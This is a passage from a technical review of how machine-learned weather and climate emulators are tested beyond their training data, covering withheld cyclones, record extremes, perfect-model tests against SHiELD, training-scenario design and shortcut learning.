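ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 are also the three models whose land cooled when the organisers warmed the whole ocean. Their errors in the withheld decade were a correct sign that they would respond wrongly to a much larger change. But a model can follow the recent warming and still respond wrongly to a larger one. The two ArchesWeather models did well after 2014, yet when the ocean was warmed, their land did not warm more than the sea. Their success after 2014 may also be partly accidental. In the benchmarking study, their land temperatures jumped abruptly between 1981 and 1994, at a time that varied randomly from run to run, and such a jump raises the temperature of every later year.

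### How much ten years can settle

The ten withheld years are better evidence about the level of warming than about its rate. Suppose that the land temperature of each year scatters around a straight trend line with a standard deviation σ, independently of other years. The standard error of a trend fitted to n years is then

standard error = σ · √( 12 / ( n(n² − 1) ) ) per year

With σ = 0.1 K, this gives an uncertainty of 0.11 K per decade for a ten-year trend, about seven times the 0.016 K per decade for the 36-year training period. Land in ERA5 warmed by roughly 0.28 K per decade between 1981 and 2014. The 95 per cent margin on a ten-year trend would be about ±0.22 K per decade, so a model that warmed at only a quarter of the right rate could pass. Real years are not fully independent, which makes the margin wider.

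A ten-year average varies much less than a single year does. With the same scatter, the difference between the 2015–2024 and 1981–1999 averages has a standard error of about 0.04 K. Chance could explain a shortfall of 0.05 K, but not one of 0.85 K, which is more than twenty times the standard error.

The decade also doesn't show whether a physics-based model would have done better, because AIMIP's GFDL-CM4 run stops in 2014. A good result is evidence of skill only for warming of a few tenths of a degree beyond the end of the training period.

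### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

Rare events need a different test, since ten ordinary years may contain none of them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran one on FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example. The team created artificial ones by removing from FourCastNet's training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the upper part of the five-step hurricane scale. The team then tested the network on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

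Removing the strong storms cut the training data by a quarter, and having less data could have made the forecasts worse. The team therefore also trained one version on the full data and a control version on data that was missing a random quarter but included all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and ran every network from 51 slightly different initial states per storm.

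The full version and the control both forecast the storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones rarely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals, while the pressure in the real storms fell below 970. When the team started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. This kind of error is especially dangerous because people in the storm's path would get a forecast of a moderate hurricane, with no sign that it was wrong.

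The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on the usual scores for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. Computing the average error on withheld ordinary years would therefore not have revealed the failure.

The training data for two more versions left out strong cyclones from only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. When tested on strong cyclones in that ocean, both versions predicted that all the storms would intensify, and many of the predicted storms reached Category 5 pressures. They did worse than the full version, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from, but far better than the version trained without any strong cyclones. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another. It could not apply what it had learned from the deep winter storms of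 the middle latitudes to strong tropical cyclones, even though those winter storms reach equally low pressures and remained in the training data for every version. Winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water vapour releases, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

This is the cleanest experiment in the section because only the training data changed, but it covers one early network and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect other models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but the experiment did not test this. StormGen, which generates storm rainfall, appears to behave differently. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a test in which the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations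 of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, were withheld from training. Given the initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, StormGen generated many storms beyond the boundary of its training data. So some networks can go beyond their most extreme training examples, though the frequency of such storms remains unknown, as it did for cBottle's cyclones.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

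Sometimes a real event exceeds anything in a model's training data, so it can test the model as a withheld extreme would. On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 millimetres of rain in a day, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometre-wide box around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in twelve hours. The highest value for that box in the training data of GraphCast and FuXi, another machine-learned weather model, was 33 millimetres.

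GraphCast predicted 55 millimetres of rain five days ahead and about 41 eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and location right five days ahead but predicted less rain than the old maximum of 33 millimetres. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues proposed that a model could succeed either by extrapolating from weaker rainstorms around Dubai or by drawing on equally heavy storms of the same type elsewhere, which they call translocation. They searched the training data between 20 and 50 degrees north and found many storms of that type with as much rain or more.

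They favour translocation for GraphCast and found no evidence of extrapolation. The parts of the input map that affected GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, so the network could in principle have learned from distant storms. This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment, because the team did not retrain GraphCast without those storms, which would have cost too much. GraphCast made poor forecasts of five storms of the same type that each brought more than 90 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, near the upper limit for the whole northern hemisphere.

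Dubai's rainfall was therefore unprecedented locally, but the model's training data included comparable rainfall elsewhere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, makes the same point about record-breaking events in general. A local record tests whether a model can apply a rule learned in one place to another. Testing whether it can go beyond everything in its training data requires an event that is extreme compared with similar events anywhere.

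### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They tested the forecasts on events that broke local heat, cold and wind records around the world, using records set in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 and events from later years. The machine-learned models predicted too few broken records and underestimated the margins by which records were broken, and their errors grew with those margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented weather.

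Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Beyond the record* (2026). Each of the three models gives a single forecast and is trained to minimise squared error, so it learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 degrees. The best single forecast is 40. If the old record is 41, only 42 and 44 break it, and on those days the forecast is on average 3 degrees too low. On days above 43, it is 4 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though 40 was the best possible forecast.

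The example shows that growing errors are not enough to establish a structural limit. But selecting the extreme days afterwards also makes HRES look too cautious, so the selection alone does not explain why HRES came out ahead. For temperature at least, the choice of ground truth is part of the explanation. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 using two-day forecasts. On record heat and cold, all three machine-learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against ECMWF's operational analysis. On record wind, HRES was more accurate against both datasets.

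They then tested four newer models that produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. They compared these with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021 and the score

S = ∫ from u to ∞ of [ F(z) − 1{x ≤ z} ]² dz

Here u is the old record, x is the value that occurred, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the record is 40 degrees and the day reaches 43, an ensemble that gave such heat a low probability gets a bad score. If the day reaches only 38, the score gets worse the more probability the ensemble gave to temperatures above 40. Because the score penalizes false alarms as well as missed records, a model cannot improve it by always predicting record extremes.

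In forecasts two days ahead, all four models beat the physics-based ensemble by 18 to 34 per cent on record heat and by 34 to 41 per cent on record cold. At ten days, the advantage on heat shrank to between 2 and 10 per cent. For wind, three models were 16 to 19 per cent better than the ensemble at two days, and the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29 per cent worse.

At a threshold far beyond the old heat records, the advantage at two days grew to between 55 and 62 per cent. This is weak evidence, because only 28 cases remained, some of them probably neighbouring points in the same heatwave, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times too often. Even at the old record, about 99 per cent of the heat advantage of Google's WeatherNext 2 came from occasions when no record fell. Fewer false alarms help forecasters, but they don't show that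 the model predicts record heat well when it comes. The evidence for cold is better, because for the most extreme cold, WeatherNext 2's average score on the records that did occur was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (0.38 against 0.74 K).

These results show that machine-learned models can forecast events that break local records. They are still consistent with the cyclone experiment, because many of the record-breaking events may have had similar events elsewhere in the training data, as Dubai's rainfall did.

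### Good tracks and weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For the 2025 storms, it compared FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) and a version of GenCast each with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and measured how much of the probability lay where the storm actually went. FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent of the storms, and GenCast did on 78 per cent.

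The percentages cover 41 of the 53 storms, because Chalumeau and colleagues kept a storm only if at least ten members of every ensemble contained it at five or more forecast times. The score therefore measures where a model places a storm, given that it predicts one. This selection probably does not favour FGN, since on average 79 per cent of its members contained the storm, compared with 66 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

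For much of the forecast period, both FGN and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. To assess position separately from strength, the team compared where each model placed its own strongest winds, whatever their speed. FGN placed them most accurately at nearly all forecast times.

A model can predict a cyclone's track well but its intensity badly. Winds hundreds of kilometres across carry the cyclone along, and such winds occur every day of the training record. Its intensity depends on a small core that occurs rarely and that a coarse grid blurs. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones still predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on the full record. Accurate track forecasts are therefore almost no evidence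 that a model can predict an unprecedented intensity.

Chalumeau and colleagues reasonably conclude, however, that weak storms alone do not show a general failure to represent cyclones. ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a network that learned ERA5 perfectly would underestimate them too. FGN and GenCast had further training on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger cyclones, yet their storms stayed closer to those in ERA5. Both models did reproduce how wind rises as pressure falls, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the operational analysis.

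The earlier criticism of cyclone intensity still holds, and so does the warning against average scores. The 2025 storms were new to the models, but the training data contained many others as strong, so the benchmark did not repeat the test that FourCastNet failed. That test matters more than the track forecasts to someone who wants the frequency of storms stronger than any in ERA5. An emulator can simulate thousands of years with little computing power, but if its storms never get much stronger than the strongest one in its training data, the extra years give no information about stronger storms. Sun and colleagues point out that checking those frequencies would take a record of at least several hundred years. ERA5 is too short, but a physics-based model can simulate a record of that length.

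## Testing against a physics-based model in place of the truth

A physics-based model can also simulate climates that have not happened yet, such as one with an ocean 4 K warmer than today's. Researchers can then check whether an emulator produces the same climate. Climate scientists call this a perfect-model test because they treat the physics-based model as if it described the world perfectly.

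### How a perfect-model test works

The tester chooses a reference model and runs it in several climates, for example with carbon dioxide at one, two, three and four times its recent level. The emulator trains on some of these climates, and the tester withholds the others. The emulator and the reference model then simulate a withheld climate under the same forcings. Because weather is chaotic, their individual days will not match, so the tester averages each simulation over many years and compares the averages place by place:

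error = √( average over the globe of (emulator − reference)² )

This number means little on its own, because two runs of the reference model would also differ slightly. Chance variations in the weather shrink with averaging but never disappear. If the years are independent, the remaining noise after N years is

noise(N) = noise(1) / √N

If one-year averages typically differ from the long-term average by 0.7 K, then 50-year averages differ from it by about 0.1 K. Even a flawless emulator would have an error of roughly this size, which climate scientists call the noise floor. Another useful comparison is the error of an alternative that needs less compute than the reference model, such as the same model on a coarser grid. An emulator with a larger error than that has little advantage except speed.

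*AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, attributes much of emulators' success to researchers' ability to check them directly against the model they imitate. Researchers cannot check the AIMIP models this way.

### The AIMIP models over a warmer sea

Because the AIMIP models learned from ERA5, physics-based models provide only a range of plausible answers for the runs in which the sea is 2 K or 4 K warmer. Henn and colleagues show one of these physics-based models, GFDL-CM4, for the 4 K run. If an AIMIP model differs from it by half a degree, either could be wrong. A disagreement about whether the land warms at all is more serious, because the reason for the warming is well understood.

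When moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat. Air over a warmer ocean contains more vapour, so the air high above the ocean warms more than the air at the surface. In the tropics, winds spread this warmth fairly evenly over sea and land. Air over land is usually drier, so it gains less heat from condensation and cools faster as it rises. For the air high above the land to be as warm as the air high above the sea, the land surface has to warm more than the sea surface.

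The simulations with observed sea temperatures and pre-industrial greenhouse gases support this. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* reports that land in these simulations warmed by 0.60 K between 1981 and 2014, compared with 0.90 K in simulations that included all the outside influences. The warmer sea alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the land warming.

The table shows how the AIMIP models responded to the uniformly warmer sea, and what each one received as "sea temperature" over land. NeuralGCM is not listed separately because it shares its simulated atmosphere with NeuralGCM-HRD.

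| Model | Air over the sea | Air over land | Sea temperature input over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Warms about as much as the sea | Warms more than the sea | None needed, since the model merges sea temperatures with its own land values |
| DLESyM | Warms about as much as the sea | Warms more than the sea | Interpolated between coasts and raised along with the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Warms | Warms, but without the extra warming | A long-term average, not raised |
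| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Warms too little | Cools | None needed, since the model predicts its own land temperature |
| cBottle-1.3 | Warms too little | Cools | 290 K everywhere, not raised |
| MD-1.5 | Warms too little | Cools | A long-term average, not raised |

Henn and colleagues suspect that the last column explains part of the disagreement. Several of these networks need a complete map as input, so their developers have to fill in a value over land. If that value stays the same while the sea warms by 4 K, the input contains a contrast between sea and land that never occurred in the training data.

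DLESyM has the opposite problem, because its developers raised the filled-in land values along with the sea temperatures, so the network received higher temperatures over land as an input. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* leaves DLESyM out of a comparison of land behaviour because this input partly prescribes the state of the land. DLESyM has a land-sea map that discourages reliance on the filled-in values, but its correct land warming is still weaker evidence than NeuralGCM's.

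The filling cannot be the whole explanation. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 all fill in constant values over land, yet the land warms in ArchesWeather and cools in the other two. Neither ACE2.1 nor NeuralGCM needs any filling, and their results are opposite. Henn and colleagues conclude that the design of the network must matter too. NeuralGCM's advantage probably comes from its equations for the large-scale flow, which carry warmth from the sea to the land even if the training data contained no sea that warm. However, both hybrid models in AIMIP come from the same group and share most of their parts, so they amount to only one example.

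Rainfall was easier to get right than temperature. Most of the models for which rainfall was submitted matched GFDL-CM4 in predicting an increase in the tropical belts where winds converge. A user who checked only rainfall could have approved a model that predicted cooling over land.

### ACE2-SOM in a withheld climate

The AIMIP result leaves open whether ACE2.1 cools the land because of its design or because of something in ERA5. Ai2 had also trained a version of ACE2, called ACE2-SHiELD, on historical climate simulations by SHiELD, a physics-based model from the laboratory that built GFDL-CM4. ACE2-SHiELD also cools the land when the sea is warmer. SHiELD has run the same experiment, so the right answer is known and the cooling is an error by the emulator. Peculiarities of ERA5 are not needed to explain it.

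Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, trained the version of ACE2 discussed earlier, which learned from climates with more carbon dioxide. They coupled both SHiELD and the emulator to a slab ocean, a single well-mixed layer of water whose temperature T follows

ρ · C · h · dT/dt = F + Q

Here ρ is the density of water, C is its heat capacity, h is the depth of the layer, F is the net flow of heat from the atmosphere and Q is a fixed estimate of the heat that ocean currents bring in. If a 50-metre layer suddenly receives an extra 8 watts per square metre, it warms at first by about 1.3 K per year, so the sea lags behind a sudden rise in carbon dioxide.

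The team ran SHiELD for 50 years at each of one, two, three and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide concentration of 363 parts per million. They trained the emulator, ACE2-SOM, on 40 years from each climate except the one with tripled carbon dioxide, then ran it in that withheld climate and compared it with SHiELD. As an alternative that needs less computing, they used SHiELD on a grid of about 400 kilometres instead of 100. This version uses roughly 25 times as much energy as ACE2-SOM.

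ACE2-SOM's error in average surface temperature was 74 per cent smaller than the coarse model's. Its error was at least 54 per cent smaller for every variable it predicts, although still above the noise floor. These figures overstate the emulator's advantage for projections, where people mostly want to know how much the climate changes. The coarse model's errors are large but similar in each climate, so they largely cancel when one climate is subtracted from another. For the change in surface temperature between one and three times the carbon dioxide, ACE2-SOM's error was only about 25 per cent smaller, and both errors were below 0.6 K. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the two models were about equally good.

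Clark and colleagues then raised carbon dioxide by 2 per cent a year for 70 years, which quadruples it. ACE2-SOM reproduced the warming at the surface and in the lower atmosphere. But in the stratosphere, its temperature and moisture jumped abruptly, which did not happen in SHiELD. The team suspects that the network had linked each range of carbon dioxide with a typical stratosphere, because its training data included only three concentrations. Training other versions on the gradual rise itself did not entirely remove the jumps.

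When carbon dioxide quadrupled abruptly, ACE2-SOM's lower atmosphere reached its final state in about 90 days instead of several years, although it had no source of energy that could have warmed it so fast. The slab ocean warmed at a realistic rate, but only because several errors in the heat flows at its surface largely cancelled. One error was that the sea radiated 5 to 10 watts per square metre too much heat upwards. To radiate that much extra heat, the sea would have had to be about 0.9 to 1.7 K warmer than SHiELD's, but it was never that warm.

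To find the cause, the team gave ACE2-SOM the same atmosphere and surface repeatedly, changing only the amount of carbon dioxide. The heat radiated by the surface should have stayed the same, because it depends on the surface's temperature and not on the gas above it. ACE2-SOM's prediction changed anyway, because carbon dioxide and sea temperature were correlated in its training data. Training on the simulation with gradually rising carbon dioxide did not fix this, because sea temperature rose along with carbon dioxide there too.

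### Varying sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately

In their June 2026 study, Clark and colleagues broke the link between the two inputs. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, raising the temperature of the whole sea surface steadily by 1 K per year. Every 30 days they changed the carbon dioxide concentration to

X(t) = 2^n(t) · X₀

where n(t) is a random number between −2 and 2, with every value equally likely, and X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level. If n is 1, the concentration is double X₀, and if n is −2, it is a quarter of X₀. For the lowest X₀, this gives anything from 91 to 1,454 parts per million. For the highest, it gives up to 16 times the 1997 level. The random number is in the exponent because the warming effect of carbon dioxide depends roughly on its logarithm, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Thirty days is roughly long enough for the stratosphere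 to adjust to each new concentration.

The new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, trained on 30 years of these simulations, 30 years of simulated historical climate and 30 years from the slab-ocean climates at one, two and four times the carbon dioxide. That is about a quarter less data than either ACE2-SHiELD or ACE2-SOM used. It also had a newer design that adds randomness to each step. To separate the effects of data and design, the team trained a control version with the same design and amount of data, but replaced the random simulations with more of the historical and slab-ocean ones. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

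In the mildest test, the models received the observed sea temperatures from 1979 to 2020 while carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level. The air near the surface should still warm, because the sea does. ACE2-SHiELD warmed too little, by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, because its temperature depended too strongly on carbon dioxide. ACE2S-SHiELD+ reproduced SHiELD's temperatures near the surface and in the stratosphere. The control version also did reasonably well, except that its stratosphere was too cold, so this test alone does not show that the random simulations were necessary.

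The test with a sea 4 K warmer did show it. The control version was somewhat better than ACE2-SHiELD, but only ACE2S-SHiELD+ was accurate. Its error in the change in air temperature was 0.22 K, about a twentieth of the sea warming.

The team also repeated the abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. They started 36 simulations a month apart and averaged them to reduce the noise from weather. SHiELD's stratosphere cooled from about 222.5 K to 215 K in about 60 days, while ACE2-SOM's took less than 15 days. ACE2S-SHiELD+ followed SHiELD at every level of the atmosphere. The control version adjusted too fast and, in a longer run, had not reached the correct final climate after ten years. Requiring energy conservation helped versions trained without the random simulations, but they still did not match SHiELD.

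ACE2S-SHiELD+ even reproduced an effect of changing clouds, although it has no cloud variable. When carbon dioxide quadruples, SHiELD has fewer clouds over the oceans within days, so less sunlight is reflected to space. The emulator predicted this drop in reflected sunlight in roughly the right places. This is encouraging because a training loss covering only a few days might fail to capture processes such as clouds.

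Very long runs were less reassuring. The team ran ACE2S-SHiELD+ for 1,000 years at one, two, three and four times the baseline level of carbon dioxide. Three of the runs were stable. In year 506 of the other, the winds in the stratosphere fluctuated, its moisture fell almost to zero within a year, and the global temperature near the surface then rose by 1.6 K over about eight years. The forcings had not changed. Clark and colleagues do not know the cause, although their comparisons suggest that neither the random training data nor the energy constraint was the main one. The older ACE2-SOM had completed all four of its 1,000-year runs without such a jump.

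One failure in about 3,500 simulated years is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If that were the true rate, a ten-year test would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of catching such a jump. But people want emulators for very long simulations, in which one would eventually happen. A user who needs thousands of years should therefore test the emulator for thousands of years, even if the reference model is too slow to run alongside it, because a sudden warming under constant forcings is suspicious even without a reference.

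### Extrapolation or a wider training set

ACE2S-SHiELD+ passed tests that its predecessors failed, but this does not mean that it can extrapolate, because Clark and colleagues had widened its training set to surround the test conditions. The training simulations included seas up to 5 K warmer than usual, combined with carbon dioxide levels both far below and far above today's. The test with a sea 4 K warmer and historical carbon dioxide lies inside that range. The test differed from the training data mainly in its pattern of sea temperatures, which followed the observed years, while the random simulations repeated an average year. The training data also included the observed pattern, but only without the added warming.

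For many users this is good enough. Someone who wants a thousand versions of a climate 3 K warmer does not need an emulator that can extrapolate if a physics-based model has already simulated the conditions around that climate. The success does not extend to conditions the training simulations left out. ACE2S-SHiELD+ does not take methane or aerosols as inputs, and the team prescribes its sea ice, so no test so far shows how it would respond to changes in them.

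The approach is also impossible with observations alone, because ERA5 contains only the combinations of sea temperature and carbon dioxide that occurred, while modellers can give SHiELD any combination. Clark and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a fully machine-learned model can both be more accurate than physics-based models for the observed period and respond plausibly to forcings like these.

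Gavin describes a related proposal, from a workshop at Ai2 in autumn 2026, to train emulators on simulations with nearly random forcings, for instance in ocean temperature. The sea surface in ERA5 changes slowly, so a network can do well by predicting that tomorrow will resemble today. If the sea then warms suddenly in an experiment, the emulator tends to stay near its previous state. Training on sudden, unrelated changes would penalise such predictions and might push the network towards the physical response. Clark and colleagues randomised carbon dioxide, but the sea in their simulations warmed smoothly, so the proposal goes further. The post gives no figures, and modellers would have to run physics-based models in ways they currently do not.

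A method from MIT chooses the training simulations systematically instead of at random. Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November, worked with much simpler emulators than ACE. These take a history of emissions and predict a temperature for each year, without simulating any weather. Developers usually train such emulators on a handful of realistic scenarios for the coming centuries. The MIT team instead looked for the emissions history e that solves

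minimise over e:  error of an emulator trained on ( e, T(e) ), measured on a set of target scenarios

where T(e) is the temperature that a simple climate model calculates from those emissions. The search starts from an arbitrary history, such as constant emissions. The program trains an emulator on it, measures the emulator's error on the target scenarios, and calculates how a small change in each year's emissions would alter that error. It then adjusts the emissions and repeats the cycle up to about a thousand times. This only works because a computer can trace small changes through the simple climate model, as it can through NeuralGCM's solver.

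The resulting histories swing up and down in ways no real economy's emissions would. An emulator trained on one of them nevertheless had a smaller error than an emulator trained on six standard scenarios, even when the team tested both on those six. The standard scenarios have the same weakness as ACE2-SOM's training data, because their emissions of different pollutants mostly rise and fall together. The emulator trained on them overestimated the cooling effect of sulphur. The emulator trained on the optimised history could separate the pollutants' effects, provided the team had included diverse target scenarios in the search.

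The search used most of the test scenarios as targets, so a good score in the simple climate model could partly reflect leaked information. Womack and colleagues therefore ran their optimised emissions through a more complex model, the MIT Earth System Model, which calculates average temperatures for bands of latitude. They tested only carbon dioxide. On a second set of policy scenarios, an emulator trained on the better of two optimised histories had a 27 per cent smaller error than one trained on the six standard scenarios. On idealised experiments, which include an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, its error was about 6 per cent smaller. Training on both optimised histories made the error on the policy scenarios 33 per cent smaller than training on the standard scenarios.

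This supports the conclusion from the ACE models that the variety of the training climates matters more than their number. It doesn't show that the emulators can extrapolate, because the better history covered a very wide range of emissions to interpolate within, from about −46 to 146 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The choice of targets also matters, since optimising only for the idealised experiments made the emulator far worse on everything else.

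According to the WebWire press release about the study, *New research could lead to faster, trustworthy AI models for climate prediction*, developers would need to run a full climate model only once instead of six or eight times. That would save a lot of supercomputer time, since one run can take months. But Womack and colleagues leave testing with a full model to future work, and an emissions history that suits a simple model may not suit one with detailed weather, ice and ocean currents.

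### Errors inherited from the reference model

However well the tester chooses the training climates, a perfect-model test measures only how faithfully the emulator reproduces the reference model. The emulator's real error has two parts:

emulator − truth = (emulator − reference) + (reference − truth)

Testing a machine-learned emulator against a physics-based model measures how far the emulator's predictions differ from the model's. The physics-based model's own error is unknown for a future climate, and an emulator that copied the model perfectly would have all of the same error.

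The second part can be large, as it is for the warming of the air high above the tropics. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* found that, between 1981 and 2014, physics-based models showed almost twice as much warming there as ERA5 did. If the real warming was 0.5 K and a reference model gives 1 K, an emulator that also gives 1 K gets a perfect score, while one that gives the correct 0.5 K fails. In the same study, a 37-run ensemble with one version of NeuralGCM came closer to ERA5 than the physics-based models did. A comparison with a physics-based reference would have counted this against it.

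The factor of two is uncertain because errors in ERA5 may account for part of it. Warming high above the tropics depends on how moist the air near the surface is. In ERA5, that air became drier until the early 1990s, which may be an artefact of the reanalysis. Other reanalyses do not agree on the drying. If the real surface air was moister, the air high above may have warmed more than it did in ERA5, and the physics-based models would be less wrong than they seem.

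Temperature extremes on land provide a clearer case, because researchers have compared emulators that share a design but were trained on different sources. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* counted days on which the average temperature exceeded thresholds between 25 and 35 °C. In 2001–2010, a period excluded from both emulators' training data, SHiELD had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many such days over land as ERA5, depending on the threshold. ACE2-SHiELD, trained on SHiELD, reproduced this excess, while ACE2-ERA5, trained on ERA5, generally matched ERA5's count. An analyst who used ACE2-SHiELD to estimate the risk of extreme heat would therefore overestimate it, even though the emulator had correctly reproduced SHiELD's behavior.

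This error is fairly easy to correct. SHiELD's typical day-to-day variations over land are about as large as ERA5's, and nearly all the excess comes from an average climate that is too warm in places that are already hot. Correcting the average in each place and season would remove most of the excess for the present climate. Nobody can check whether the same correction is right in a climate 4 K warmer.

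The same comparison found an error that the emulators had not inherited. In summer, an unusually warm or cool spell over land affects later temperatures, partly because the soil stores moisture. The correlation between one day's temperature anomalies and a later day's fell below 0.1 after 12 days in SHiELD and 11 days in ERA5, but within 8 days in the ACE2 emulators. Since anomalies persisted longer in both sources, the error must have arisen in the emulators. The ACE2 emulators do not track soil moisture, but this cannot be the only reason, because NeuralGCM does not track it either and its summer temperature anomalies seem to persist longer. A better reference model would fix the excess of hot days but not this error.

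Using several reference models helps separate a design's own errors from those it inherits from the reference. Suppose one reference model warms a region by 2 K and another by 4 K. If a design gives 2 K after training on the first and 4 K after training on the second, it can learn either response, and its errors will mostly be those of the reference. If it gives 3 K both times, the answer comes from the design. With only one reference model, a tester could not distinguish a design that learns the response it is shown from one that happens to produce the right number.

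The spread between reference models also gives a rough idea of how uncertain the second part of the error is. Across 16 land regions, the hottest summer temperatures in ACE2-SHiELD typically differed from SHiELD's by 0.56 K, while those in CAM6, an independent physics-based model, differed by 1.19 K. The choice of reference model can therefore matter about twice as much as the emulator's own error, which a test against SHiELD alone would not have shown.

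Testing an emulator against more physics-based models does not reveal errors that all those models share. These models have a better record on global temperature than on the details, and many of them simulate too much warming high above the tropics. An emulator could be trained and tested on each of the models with this error, pass every time, and still overestimate that warming.

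## Testing whether a correct result has the right cause

An emulator can reproduce the observed warming for a reason that no longer applies in a different climate. If it learned from the same record, the match does little to rule this out. In terms of probability,

odds of the right cause after the match = odds before × P(match | right cause) / P(match | wrong cause)

Suppose emulators are trained to match the record, and as a result 95 per cent of those with the right cause match it, but so do 80 per cent of those with a wrong cause. A match then multiplies the odds that an emulator has the right cause by only about 1.2. If the record had not been used in training, and only 10 per cent of emulators with a wrong cause matched it, a match would multiply those odds by 9.5.

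A mismatch is more informative than a match, and some emulators fail to reproduce the warming trend even over the years they were trained on. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, by Baxter, Rucker and colleagues at the University of Chicago, compares land temperature trends from 1981 to 2014. The middle 90 per cent of the AIMIP runs had temperature changes between −0.28 and 1.18 K over the 34 years. Physics-based models ranged from 0.63 to 1.06 K, and land in ERA5 warmed by 0.96 K. Without MD-1.5, in which land cooled, the AIMIP range is 0.26 to 1.24 K, more than twice as wide as that of the physics-based models. Warming of 0.96 K over 34 years is about 0.00002 K per six-hour step, so missing it barely affects the training loss.

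### Omitted inputs and shortcuts

A simple regression shows how a perfect match can have the wrong cause. Let s be the warming of the sea and c the rise in carbon dioxide, each scaled to go from 0 in 1981 to 1 in 2014. Suppose that land temperature really follows

y = 0.6 s + 0.3 c

so that the land warms by 0.9 K. An analyst who has no data on carbon dioxide, and fits y to s alone, gets

slope = 0.6 + 0.3 · δ

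where δ is the rise in c for each unit rise in s. In this record δ is 1, so the fitted rule is y = 0.9 s. It matches every year, but a third of its slope is really the effect of carbon dioxide. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. If the sea warms by one unit while carbon dioxide stays the same, the rule predicts 0.9 K of land warming instead of 0.6 K.

An analyst who has both inputs can make a different error. The rule y = 0.9 c also matches every year, but it predicts no land warming when only the sea warms. This rule is a shortcut, meaning it relies on a correlation that gives right answers in the training data and fails when that correlation no longer holds. The shortcut may be easier to learn than the sea's effect on the land, because carbon dioxide is a single number that rises smoothly, while the sea's effect depends on a whole map of temperatures and on the winds.

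The AIMIP models do not have carbon dioxide as an input, so omitted-variable bias is the main danger for them. Rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss have cooled the lower stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up. Ozone is not an input either, yet Baxter and colleagues found that most of the models cooled the lower stratosphere anyway. This agreement with ERA5 is a warning sign, because nothing in the inputs would cause the cooling. ACE2.1 was an exception, with almost no temperature trend in the stratosphere, but it also barely warmed the land.

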